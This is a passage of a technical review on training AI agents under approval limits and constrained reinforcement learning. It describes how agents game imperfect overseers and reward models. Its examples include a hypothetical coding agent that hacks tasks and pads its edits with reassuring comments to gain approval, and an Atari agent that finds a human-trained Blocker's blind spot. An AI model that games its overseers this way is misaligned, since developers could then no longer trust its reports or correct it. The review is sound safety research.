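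To prevent this, they kept the same reward but added minimum levels for three measures of reasoning quality:

- **Consistency.** A language model judges whether the final answer follows from the reasoning. The minimum is 95%.
- **Accurate description.** A second judge sees the image and checks each sentence that makes a claim about it. On average, 95% of these sentences must be right.
- **Accurate location.** The model draws boxes around the objects it mentions, and a program compares them with the correct boxes. The minimum average score is 0.7.

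The first two measures count only when the final answer is correct, because otherwise the model could meet the limits by reasoning carefully towards wrong answers. The researchers normalised each signal separately, started every multiplier at 1 and let it vary between 0 and 5.

They tested models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on seven benchmarks of spatial reasoning: CVBench-2D, CVBench-3D, MindCube, MMVP, OmniSpatial, RealWorldQA and SAT-Real. The larger model averaged 67.2% accuracy, two points higher than with the ordinary reward. Accuracy rose on five benchmarks and fell slightly on two, and more than half of the total gain came from MindCube. The smaller model gained about one point. The share of accurate sentences in the larger model's descriptions rose from 72.7% to 86.0%, well short of the 95% required in training. The test used a stronger judge than training did, which may explain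 part of the shortfall.

The comparison between ways of using the quality scores is more informative for choosing a method:

| How the larger model was trained | Correct answers | Answers that contradict the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness and format only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Quality scores added before normalising | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Rewards multiplied by quality scores | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Normalised separately, all weights fixed at 1 | 66.3% | 1.1% |
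| Normalised separately, adaptive multipliers | 67.2% | 1.7% |

Most of the improvement in consistency came from simply adding quality scores to the reward. The next step, from 4.2% to 1.1%, combined two changes: normalising the scores separately and scoring accurate description as well as consistency and location. Making the multipliers adaptive then raised accuracy by 0.8 points but slightly increased contradictions.

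That last gain is small enough to be due to chance. The benchmarks contain about 6,300 questions, but the average gives equal weight to a benchmark with only 150, so the standard error of the average is about 0.8 points. The direction is what one would expect if the model had more consistency than it needed. But a developer who fixed every weight at 1, without any search, would have got nearly the same model.

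The weighted sum almost matched the constrained method, even though the researchers didn't search for good weights. They tried only one set of fixed weights after separate normalisation and only one mixture before it. This counts against the argument that weights need careful tuning. Separate normalisation may have made the weight easier to choose by putting the signals on a common scale.

Separate normalisation helps when the answers in a group differ only slightly on a signal. Contrary to another claim by Kancheti and colleagues, it can't help when the signal is the same for every answer, because each answer's score then equals the group's average and earns zero credit with or without separate normalisation.

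The check on descriptions comes close to step approval, since the judge scores one sentence at a time and sees only the reasoning up to that point. But training averages these scores over the whole answer and gives every sentence the same credit, so a false sentence in a mostly accurate answer can still be reinforced. The model could also raise its average by adding true but unimportant descriptions, though the judge excludes sentences that make no claim about the image.

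### Tool use and requests for human help

The experiments so far mostly concerned single answers. In *CAPO*, Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026) studied agents that handle customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They limited how often an agent passed a customer to a human and how many more tool calls it made than a reference solution. Both measures are counts over a whole conversation and don't show whether any particular request for help was reasonable.

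Their method, constraint-aware prompt optimization, leaves the agent's network unchanged and rewrites its written instructions. After each round, a multiplier rises for every limit the agent has broken, and the next rewrite gives that problem more attention. In one version, a separate language model learns through GRPO to write better instructions. The researchers compared this version with agents trained directly under two sets of fixed penalties. For an agent with 8 billion parameters, the results were:

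| Domain | Method | Tasks solved | Human requests per 100 conversations | Extra tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | *Limit* | | 30 | 200% |
| | Lower fixed penalties | 30% | 20 | −20% |
| | Higher fixed penalties | 15% | 60 | 3% |
| | Adaptive rewriting | 30% | 0 | −79% |
| Shop | *Limit* | | 30 | 60% |
| | Lower fixed penalties | 25% | 20 | 109% |
| | Higher fixed penalties | 2.5% | 15 | 2% |
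| | Adaptive rewriting | 22.5% | 5 | 6% |
| Telecoms | *Limit* | | 60 | 40% |
| | Lower fixed penalties | 0% | 5 | 71% |
| | Higher fixed penalties | 0% | 10 | 115% |
| | Adaptive rewriting | 12.5% | 12.5 | 10% |

Adaptive rewriting met the limits in all three domains, and each set of fixed penalties met them in one. The higher penalties met the limits in the shop domain by producing an agent that solved one task in forty. In the airline domain, the agent asked for human help more often under the higher penalties than under the lower ones, even though each request was penalized more heavily. With a 32-billion-parameter agent, both sets of penalties met every limit, but the agent solved fewer tasks than it did with adaptive instructions in every comparison except one tie.

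These results don't isolate the effect of adaptive penalties, because one method changed the agent's instructions and the other changed its network. The researchers also tried only two sets of penalties, neither tuned to a particular domain.

Searches that rewrote instructions using fixed weights are a closer comparison, although their search procedures also differed. The adaptive method met every limit in all six combinations of three domains and two GPT models, while two fixed-weight methods each did so in one. Every fixed weight was 1, so these baselines hadn't been tuned either. Some margins were tiny. In one airline test with only 20 tasks, the adaptive method made 104.9% extra tool calls against a limit of 105%.

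The adaptive method also needed tuning. Dong and colleagues tried four multiplier step sizes in two domains, and only one met the limits in both. With the other three, the airline agent made 127.9% extra tool calls. Ramirez and colleagues found a much wider range of usable step sizes in their classifier experiment, which allowed 10,000 updates for the multiplier to reach the right value. The search by Dong and colleagues lasted at most six rounds.

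The researchers set each limit relative to measurements of a reference policy, which used the original instructions. Tightening the limit on one behavior too far made the other behavior worse. With extra tool calls limited to 100%, an airline agent made 80% extra calls and asked for human help 20 times per 100 conversations. With a limit of 50%, the multiplier rose to its maximum, extra calls rose to 92%, and requests for help rose to 95 per 100 conversations.

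### Making one reward depend on another

A developer can prioritize one reward over another in GRPO by granting the second only when the first is high enough. Liu and colleagues tried this after finding that weights gave them little control over priorities. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using at most 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and tried weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on length. On AIME, a set of competition problems, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased that share.

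At any of the three lower weights, a correct long answer scores more than a wrong short one. Correctness therefore has priority in ranking individual answers, but not in ranking policies. The original model solved 55.4% of the AIME problems and kept 14.4% of its answers within the length target. After training with equal weights and separate normalisation, it solved 53.1% and kept 99.8% within the target. Leaving normalisation aside, the original model has a higher weighted total than the trained one only if the weight on length is below about 0.03, so even 0.25 was far too high to protect accuracy.

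The length penalty in *Nanbeige4.2-3B* has the same weakness, because a policy whose outputs are slightly less accurate but much shorter can still receive a higher average reward.

Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only for correct answers. Accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. On four other mathematics benchmarks, accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +1.9 points. Lowering the weight on length now steadily increased the share of long answers, as a developer would expect. They tried the same four weights with both versions of the reward, which makes this the fairest test of weights in these studies. Both signals, correctness and length, were properties of final answers.

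The new reward doesn't give correctness strict priority in ranking policies either, because a large gain in brevity can still outweigh a small loss of accuracy. But it no longer rewards short, wrong answers, which are the easiest way to earn a plain length reward early in training.

Other ways of making rewards depend on each other did worse. Kancheti and colleagues got their lowest accuracy when they multiplied rewards by quality scores, and 19.6% of answers contradicted the reasoning. Girgis and colleagues trained directly on the driving score, which is zero whenever the car breaks a hard rule. The trained model scored 0.612 on real scenes, below the starting model's 0.651. With this reward, an attempt that breaks one rule scores no better than one that breaks several, so GRPO can't reward partial progress towards safe driving.

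Liu and colleagues' version avoids that problem because the model always receives the more important reward. Applied to the coding agent, it would pay approval on every task and add outcome reward, times a weight $v$, only if the task's approval reached 0.80. If each policy's approval is the same on every task, the totals are:

| Policy | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Timid | $0.96 + 0.10v$ |
| Careful | $0.95 + 0.50v$ |
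| Plain | $0.80 + 0.60v$ |
| Hack | $0.40$ |

The careful policy has the highest total reward for any $v$ between 0.025 and 1.5, and the plain policy has the highest above that. The hacking policy never has the highest total at any weight, and mixing it with another policy lowers the total. An agent that starts out hacking every task can still learn from small differences in approval, whereas a reward that fell to zero below the threshold would give GRPO no differences to learn from. The developer still has to choose the threshold of 0.80, and a hack that the overseer approves of would earn both rewards.

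## Does the limit hold when approval is judged imperfectly?

An approval limit relies on an overseer's scores, and overseers make mistakes. True approval here means the score the overseer would give with enough time and information to judge correctly. The limit protects a developer only if the scores are close to true approval for the behaviour that training finds.

### How outcome reward selects mistakes

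Errors in judging approval matter most near the limit. If the limit is 0.80 and a plan deserves an approval score of 0.95, an error of 0.05 changes nothing, but the same error can let through a plan that deserves 0.78. When approval and outcome reward conflict, the least approved behaviour still allowed usually gets the most outcome reward, so training moves the agent towards the limit, where small errors can change whether a plan is allowed.

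Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 flawed plans, each with a true approval of 0.70, and the overseer's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. A plan passes a limit of 0.80 only if the overseer overrates it by at least two standard deviations, which has a probability of 2.3%. About 23 plans pass, with an average score of 0.82 instead of the correct 0.70. The agent then chooses the one with the highest outcome reward.

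If we add one honest plan with a true approval of 0.85 and a lower outcome reward than the others, it passes 84% of the time, but the agent will almost never use it. Although the overseer rejects nearly 98% of the flawed plans, the chance that it rejects all 1,000 is about one in ten billion. With ten flawed plans, at least one would pass 21% of the time, and with a hundred, 90%.

The example assumes that the overseer makes the same error each time it scores the same plan, as a fixed reward model does. If the errors were independent, averaging ten scores would cut the standard deviation to 0.016, and a flawed plan would pass only if that average were off by more than six standard deviations.

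If the errors in approval are normally distributed, the limit still stops plans that fall well below it. A plan that deserves 0.60 passes about three times in 100,000. But an overseer with a blind spot might give 0.95 to a plan that deserves 0.10, and even a perfect judge of single steps can pass a hack made of steps that each look fine.

### The pressure each rule puts on the score

Training can also teach an agent to raise its scores without improving its work. Suppose the hypothetical coding agent can add reassuring comments to its edits, which raise any policy's approval by 0.04 but take time and cost 0.02 in outcome reward. If the agent uses one policy for every task, the rules give these results:

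| Rule | Policy chosen | Adds comments? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with $w = 2$ | Careful | Yes |
| Approval of at least 0.80 | Plain | No |
| Approval of at least 0.84 | Plain | Yes |
| Approval of at least 0.95 | Careful | No |
| Strict priority without slack | Timid | Yes |

Under the weighted sum, the agent gains from adding the comments at any weight above 0.5, however high approval already is. Under a limit, it gains only if the comments make a policy with a higher outcome reward admissible. With the limit at 0.84, they let the agent use plain for an outcome reward of 0.58, instead of careful for 0.50. Strict priority creates the strongest incentive to raise the score, because the agent would add the comments even if it lost all its outcome reward by doing so.

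A constraint therefore gives the agent no reason to seek more approval when it meets the limit with room to spare, but an agent held exactly at the limit can still gain from undeserved approval. If the coding agent can mix policies under an average limit of 0.80, the comments raise the share of hacked tasks from 27% to 35%. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while average cost exceeds the limit. This removes any reward for doing better than the limit requires, but an agent at the limit can still gain from being misjudged.

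Strict priority optimizes approval hardest, but it doesn't always give the worst result. With the 1,000 flawed plans and the honest one, it picks the plan with the highest score, which is the honest plan about 41% of the time. Under the limit, the honest plan almost never wins. When errors are normally distributed, a higher score is still evidence of a better plan, and the limit ignores differences in score above 0.80. The comparison reverses if a worthless plan fools the overseer into scoring it 0.99 and nothing else scores as high. Strict priority then always selects that plan, while the limit selects it only if it also has the highest outcome reward among the plans that meet the limit.

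### Stopping before the score misleads

Reward models can mislead in this second way when a model is trained against them far enough. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as a regime in which raising the measured reward lowers the true one. In earlier experiments, Leo Gao and colleagues used a trusted reward model in place of human raters and found that true quality first rose and then fell as training continued. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that results fall further from the ideal when the reward model has larger errors, and when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weaker.

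Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, tried to stop at the turning point, which they call the proxy point. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of a conversation. They scored each line on how closely its wording matched the line a person had written, using a metric called METEOR, and on whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question.

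To find the proxy points, they trained five agents on each score alone and tracked a separate evaluation, which rose and then fell in both cases. They then fitted a surface showing how the evaluation depended on both scores together. The surface peaked at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. These values differed from the turning points for each score alone and worked better as limits.

The constrained agents had to stay as close as possible to the original model while bringing both scores to their proxy points. One version treated these points as minimums, and another treated them as exact targets, using multipliers that could become negative and push a score back down. Both versions beat a weighted sum with the best weights from ten trial runs, which was also the number of runs used to find the proxy points. The exact-target version did slightly better than the minimum version by the end,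 perhaps because the minimum version let the intent score drift above its proxy point.

The targets had to be fairly accurate, since raising or lowering them by 10% gave worse results. Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for them within a single training run of twice the usual length, repeatedly training to a pair of targets, checking the evaluation and moving the targets. This worked well, though the search sometimes settled on a pair that was only locally best. They caution that the range of workable targets was small, so the starting guesses may already have included a good pair.

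The evaluation is a weak point. It averaged six automatic measures of wording and variety, and the researchers chose it because it would show overoptimization, not because it matched human ratings. The experiment shows that a constraint can make good use of a known turning point, but it provides little evidence about how often real reward models have one or how easily a developer could find it.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* tested the method in a harder setting. A reward model with 8 billion parameters stood in for human judgment, and smaller models of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters were trained to imitate it. The constraint kept the smaller model's score near its threshold, but quality as judged by the larger model kept changing. Many behaviours can earn the same score, so an agent's answers can stop deserving their score even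 though the score stays the same.

The same paper measured how unreliable the score becomes. When answers contained only word choices that were plausible given the reward model's training data, the smaller model agreed with the larger one on 75.91% of comparisons. When they contained other word choices, agreement fell to 58.10%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The paper's method penalises these unfamiliar choices and produced the highest-quality answers in its tests. The equivalent for approval would be to set a minimum and also keep the agent's steps similar to ones the overseer has shown it can judge.

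### Good enough at inference time

A developer can also apply a limit while a trained model writes its answer, without changing the network. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* does this with Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which people pursue one main goal and accept anything good enough on the others. For each token, the method takes ten candidates and estimates how helpful and how harmless the resulting answers would be. It then calculates an approximate multiplier for the harmlessness limit and uses it to choose among them.

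To choose the limit, the researchers generated answers with an ordinary model and grouped them by harmlessness score, from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers scoring −12 or higher to be harmless. With a limit of −12, the method won or tied on helpfulness 22.3% more often than a method using fixed weights, but the fixed-weight method did better on harmlessness. Stricter limits reduced helpfulness, and beyond a certain level they hardly improved harmlessness.

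However, the 90% figure applies to answers the model wrote without searching for the most helpful one above −12. That search could favour answers whose harm the reward model fails to detect, just as outcome reward favours the 23 flawed plans. The fixed network limits the damage, because the method can choose only among words to which the model already assigns high probability. The paper does not settle whether satisficing reduces overoptimization.

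A single limit may also be wrong for many prompts. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) proves that, in its setting, the best reward has a threshold that differs from prompt to prompt.

### A human who blocks actions

An early experiment made approval a hard constraint on every action. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent learn to play Atari games and replaced any action that would cause a catastrophe with a safe one. The agent received a penalty each time. After about four and a half hours, a neural network called the Blocker, trained to imitate the person's decisions, took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

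The researchers defined a catastrophe for each game. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner dying on the first level. An overseer could prevent all of these at the last moment, without any skill at the game.

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, blocking cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but didn't eliminate them.

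Saunders and colleagues also tried using penalties without blocking after the human had left. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a game, so causing a catastrophe could never be worthwhile, but the agents kept causing them. In Pong, an agent that had mastered the game still attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 games, and the rate fell only when the researchers switched learning off. They concluded that the agent kept forgetting to avoid the bottom of the screen and had to relearn this. A very large weight can make the right policy optimal without keeping the agent on it during training, whereas a block works even when the agent forgets.

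#### Where the Blocker failed

In Road Runner, an agent can score more by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where it can earn more points than on the harder second level. An early Blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, and deaths were rare at first. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the Coyote to kill it there. The Blocker missed this version, probably because the position looked unlike its training examples, and deaths rose almost to the level without oversight.

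The agent had in effect searched for situations that the Blocker misjudged, and the game's score rewarded it for finding one. The Pong Blocker still worked against an agent that had already learned to seek out the forbidden zone, but the boundary there was a simple line on the screen. Most judgments about code lack such a simple boundary and are more like those in Road Runner.

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and then retrained it, which reduced deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. They could do this because they could see every death in the game, but a developer may not notice when an overseer starts approving bad code.

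#### The human time required

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time needed by multiplying the seconds per observation, the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to learn from. For Pong, this gives

$$0.8 \text{ s} \times 166 \times 120 \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}.$$

The middle number is low because a new agent attempts catastrophes often, and it rose to about 100,000 once the agent had learned to avoid them. If the researchers had started with such an agent, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, they estimated at least a year. This kind of oversight takes longer with safer agents because the overseer has to wait longer for each mistake worth learning from.

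Later work automates more of the overseer's job. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent decides when to interrupt a robot and what the robot should do instead, with a human available as a backup. The agent keeps learning alongside the robot's policy, which should help when the robot starts doing things that were not in a fixed Blocker's training data.

### New inputs, margins and fresh checks

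Even with a perfect overseer, a policy that meets a limit on its training tasks may fail to meet it on new ones, as the arithmetic models trained by Girgis and colleagues did. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of constraints but note that requirements enforced through fixed penalties may not generalise any better.

One remedy is to add a safety margin to the limit. With the same 1,000 flawed plans and one honest plan, the effect would be:

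| Limit | Flawed plans expected to pass | Chance that at least one passes | Chance that the honest plan passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 23 | Nearly 100% | 84% |
| 0.85 | 1.4 | 74% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.03 | 3% | 16% |

A margin of 0.10 stops almost all the flawed plans but usually excludes the honest one too. The margin's effect also depends on how widely the agent searches. Among 100,000 flawed plans, about three would pass even at 0.90.

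A second overseer with independent errors works better than a small margin. If both must give at least 0.80, 0.5 flawed plans pass on average, and the honest plan passes 71% of the time. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that combining reward models reduces reward hacking. However, overseers with similar training may share blind spots. In the tests with the 8-billion-parameter judge, groups of four reward models still suffered from overoptimization.

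#### Confidence bounds

A developer can calculate how large a margin the test sample requires. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, describe HC-RLHF, which trains under a deliberately pessimistic limit and then tests the finished model on prompts held back from training. For approval, the test would require

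$$\hat{A} - t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \ge c,$$

where $\hat{A}$ is average approval on $n$ new tasks, $s$ is the standard deviation between tasks, and $t$ depends on the confidence required. With 400 tasks, a standard deviation of 0.20 and 90% confidence, the average would have to reach 0.813 to pass a limit of 0.80. If the model fails, the method returns no model at all.

The researchers compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five limits on harm. Both methods met the three loosest, but only HC-RLHF met the two strictest. They ran each comparison once, so chance could explain part of the difference. In 30 further runs at the loosest limit, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. Every candidate model in those runs passed HC-RLHF's final test, so the runs don't show how well the test catches unsafe models.

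The guarantee also covers only a single attempt. If a developer keeps training new candidates until one passes, and each unsafe candidate has a 10% chance of passing, the chance of releasing an unsafe model could reach 65% within ten attempts.

More importantly, the test uses the same learned cost model as training. It can detect when a model does worse on new prompts, but not when the cost model misjudges responses to both old and new prompts. A larger sample would make the estimated score more precise without correcting the cost model's errors. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, an assumption that may fail if people reword requests to avoid detection.

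#### Scores that training hasn't used

A second evaluation can catch flawed plans that a confidence bound misses. If an independent overseer with equally large errors rescored the 23 flawed plans, their average score would fall from 0.82 to about 0.70, and the plan with the highest reward would have a 2.3% chance of passing again. A developer can therefore estimate how much of an agent's approval is undeserved by comparing its training scores with a separate overseer's scores for the same work.

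The new judgments can also improve the original overseer. Li and colleagues learn safety limits from people's comparisons. They first train a cost model on existing data, then collect new labels while the policy learns. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback only slows overoptimization, and that each round helps less than the last.

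Once a developer trains against the second overseer or uses it to choose among many candidates, the process will favor that overseer's mistakes too. The developer therefore has to keep some evaluations out of both training and model selection, and pay for expert judgments that it can use only a few times.

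## What constraints and strict priorities cost

Enforcing an approval limit requires independent expert checks, and the agent gives up outcome reward to meet the limit. With a Lagrangian method, a developer can read this tradeoff directly from the multiplier.

### The multiplier as a price

When training has fully converged, the multiplier equals the outcome reward the agent would gain per unit by which the developer relaxes the limit. Suppose the hypothetical coding agent can mix policies and earns an outcome reward of 0.636 when its average approval must be at least 0.80. Lowering the limit to 0.79 raises the reward to 0.645. The agent gains about 0.009 in outcome reward for a 0.01 drop in approval, so the multiplier is 0.909.

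Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024) prove in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the multiplier equals the rate at which outcome reward is lost as the limit tightens, and that this rate never falls as the limit tightens further. In the coding example, requiring approval of up to 0.40 loses no outcome reward. Each additional unit of required approval loses 0.909 of outcome reward between 0.40 and 0.95, and 40 between 0.95 and 0.96. At a limit of exactly 0.95, the multiplier can take any value from 0.909 to 40, because loosening the limit gains little outcome reward and tightening it loses a lot.

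The multiplier measures the rate at which tightening the limit lowers the reward being maximized, but it does not necessarily determine the policy, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues warn. A multiplier of 0.909 is consistent with both a limit of 0.41, where the agent hacks nearly every task, and a limit of 0.94, where it hacks one in 55.

The multiplier is also misleading if training stops too early. If it started at zero and is still rising, it understates the gain from relaxing the limit, and if it has overshot, it overstates that gain. A developer can check by training again with a looser limit and comparing test results, but small changes are hard to measure. Detecting a gain of two standard errors would take about 22,000 test tasks per policy if the limit were relaxed by 0.01, but only about 900 if it were relaxed by 0.05.

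When GRPO normalises the two signals separately, the multiplier applies to the rescaled scores, so the developer has to undo the normalisation before interpreting the multiplier as the rate at which outcome reward trades off against approval.

A hacked outcome reward is worse, because it can reverse what the multiplier means. When the limit drops from 0.80 to 0.79, the agent hacks more tasks, so outcome reward rises by 0.009 while true value falls by 0.009. The multiplier makes it look as if more approval reduces useful work, when it would actually increase it. Between 0.95 and 0.96, however, the multiplier of 40 reflects a real loss, since the agent is replacing careful work with timid work. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to examine the extra tasks that pass under the looser limit.

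### How much data a limit requires

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, work out how much experience an algorithm needs to solve a constrained problem. Their problem has $S$ states and $A$ actions, and a simulator that shows what happens after any action in any state. The algorithm must find a policy whose total discounted reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of simulator samples it needs is

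$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2} \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}.$$

The smaller number applies if the policy may fall short of the required total approval by up to $\varepsilon$. It matches the requirement for a problem without a constraint, so an approximate constraint needs essentially no extra data. The larger number applies if the policy may not fall short. Here $\zeta$ is the highest attainable total approval minus the required total. Vaswani and colleagues also prove that, on the hardest problems, no algorithm can improve on the larger number by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

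The comparison is simpler in average approval per step. If $z = (1-\gamma)\zeta$ is the room on that scale, ruling out violations multiplies the data requirement by $1/z^2$. The highest approval in the coding example is 0.96. For a problem with the same room, 1,000 states, 10 actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$ (an average error of 0.05 per step), the formulas give 40 million samples with small violations and the following numbers without:

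| Approval limit | Room $z$ | Increase in data | Samples with no violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.46 | 5 times | 0.19 billion |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 39 times | 1.6 billion |
| 0.90 | 0.06 | 278 times | 11 billion |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 10,000 times | 400 billion |

The increase comes from how precisely the algorithm must measure approval. To guarantee that the agent meets the limit, the algorithm must aim above it by some margin $m$. The agent can always gain that much approval by using its most approved policy on a share $m/z$ of tasks, which lowers outcome reward by at most $m/z$. To keep this loss below 0.05, the margin must be at most $0.05z$, and the error in measuring approval must be smaller still. The algorithm must therefore measure approval to within 0.008 when the limit is 0.80 and 0.0005 when it is 0.95.

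A language model's state is its whole transcript, so $S$ is too large for the formulas to predict how much data its training needs. The argument about precision doesn't depend on $S$, though. If approval varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.20, measuring one policy's average with a standard error of 0.008 takes 625 tasks, and reducing the standard error to 0.0005 takes 160,000.

Newer results show the same dependence on room. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) covers learning without a simulator, where the agent has to reach each situation by acting. For tasks of $H$ steps, the agent needs about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ attempts if small violations are allowed and $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ if none are. The ratio is again $1/z^2$, where $z = \zeta/H$ is the room per step. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained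 Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) shows that when the limit applies to a long-run average, the number of samples needed for zero violations also grows with the inverse square of the room.

### Limits that no policy can meet

If the limit is above the highest attainable approval, no policy can meet it and the multiplier never settles. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021), which gives each state its own multiplier, proves that the multiplier goes to infinity in any state where every policy breaks the limit.

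The multiplier can grow too slowly to notice. Suppose the coding agent's developer sets an impossible limit of 0.97, and the multiplier starts at zero with a step size of 0.1. The hack falls 0.57 short, so the multiplier passes 0.909 in 16 rounds and the agent switches to careful work. The shortfall is then only 0.02, so the multiplier grows by 0.002 a round. It takes about 19,500 more rounds to reach 40, where the agent becomes timid. A developer who stopped after 1,000 rounds would have a careful agent and a multiplier of about 2.9, with no obvious sign of trouble.

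A limit of 0.955 can be met, but the multiplier would climb even more slowly, so a steady rise doesn't prove that a limit is impossible to meet. Training once for approval alone is a better test because it estimates the highest approval level that can be reached.

Larger multipliers can also destabilise training. Roy and colleagues trained a video-game agent that failed to meet one of its limits. The multiplier for that limit kept growing until the network that predicted rewards diverged and performance collapsed. Normalising the multipliers prevented the collapse.

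Ding and colleagues would let training relax the limit, subject to a penalty that the developer specifies. Training keeps relaxing the limit as long as this gains more outcome reward than it adds in penalty. Suppose relaxing the limit of 0.97 by $x$ incurs a penalty of $50x^2$. At $x = 0.02$, the limit is 0.95 and the penalty grows at a rate of 2 per unit of relaxation. Giving up approval gains outcome reward at a rate of 40 per unit just above 0.95, but only 0.909 just below it. Training therefore stops at 0.95 and produces the careful policy.

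With a cost of $5x^2$, the method would relax the limit to 0.879, and the agent would hack 13% of tasks. Any coefficient on $x^2$ between about 23 and 1,000 selects careful. That range is proportionally as wide as the range of fixed weights that selects careful, from 0.909 to 40. In this example, then, the method solves the problem of impossible limits but doesn't make tuning easier.

### Violations during training

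The plain multiplier rises only in response to violations, so under a limit of 0.80 the coding agent hacked for 23 rounds before it first switched to careful work. Raising the step size from 0.1 to 1 would cut this to three rounds but cause larger swings afterwards.

Reported totals can hide violations. Liu, Li and Yang add up the differences from the limit over all training episodes and count a violation only if the sum is on the wrong side of zero, so good episodes cancel bad ones. The oscillating coding agent is careful for eight rounds and hacks for three, and its total violation over each cycle is zero by this measure. Liu, Li and Yang credit Efroni and others with a stricter measure that adds up only the violations, which gives a total of 1.2 per cycle.

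Strict priority doesn't guarantee safe behaviour during learning. The safety assurance in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* covers only the policy reached at the end of learning. A weighted sum has the same limitation.

How much a bad action during training matters depends on where the agent trains. In an isolated copy of a software project, a bad edit does little direct damage, although the agent may learn a habit that is hard to remove. An agent that trains on live systems could delete real data. Its developer needs a way to block unacceptable actions before they take effect, because a multiplier adjusts the penalty only afterwards.

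### Plans the agent would want to revise

Even after training has converged, a limit on an expected total can produce plans that look wrong halfway through. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives a two-step example. A rover must cross a cave by tunnel A or tunnel B, and its expected wheel damage must not exceed 5. If it heads for tunnel A, its sensor reports rocks half the time. The expected damage from going through A is 8 after a report of rocks and 2 after a clear reading. The average of 5 is within the limit, so the best plan, with an expected reward of 12, is to go through A even when the sensor reports rocks and the expected damage is above 5.

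Now suppose the sensor reports rocks. The rover is still undamaged, and it could take tunnel B and stay within the limit. If it planned again from this point with the same limit, it would switch to B. The original plan sends it through the rocks anyway, because the clear readings in other runs offset the damage in this one. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

Letting the rover replan doesn't fully solve the problem, because a rover that heads for A and then changes course earns less on average than the 10 it would have earned by choosing B at the start.

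A constraint can also make an agent too careful by forcing it to compensate for bad luck that it could have had but didn't. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyses an example by Haviv in which an agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states. Half the time, the agent starts in a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever it does. Otherwise, it chooses between an option that pays $10 a step and a riskier one that pays $20 a step but puts it in bad states 10% of the time. The riskier option is within the limit by itself, but choosing it would bring the average across the two cases to 15%, so the agent must take the $10 option.

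Chong and colleagues show that the original plan remains optimal if the limit changes to what the rest of the plan has left over, 5% in this case. They also show that, under their optimality conditions, the same multiplier works in every state the agent can reach. A weighted sum with a fixed weight therefore doesn't have this problem. Neither does strict priority without slack, because a policy with the highest total approval must also have the highest approval from every state it reaches; otherwise, a better continuation would raise the total.

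To fix this, Ho and colleagues propose applying the limit, at every point in the task, to the damage so far plus the damage still expected. An agent then always has an optimal plan that involves no random choices and that it has no reason to revise. In the cave, the rover takes tunnel B from the start, and its expected reward falls from 12 to 10.

A coding agent that follows its trained network wouldn't replan, so it would carry out the odd plan. The conflict would appear if the agent searched for a new plan during the task, or if an overseer checked halfway through and found that the rest of the plan broke the limit.

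### Judging every step

Limits on individual steps avoid some of these problems but need more judgements. Suppose a training round has 1,000 tasks with eight attempts each, and every attempt takes 40 steps. Outcome reward needs 8,000 test runs, whereas approval for every step needs 320,000 judgements. A weighted sum of outcome reward and step approval needs the same number of judgements if it scores every step.

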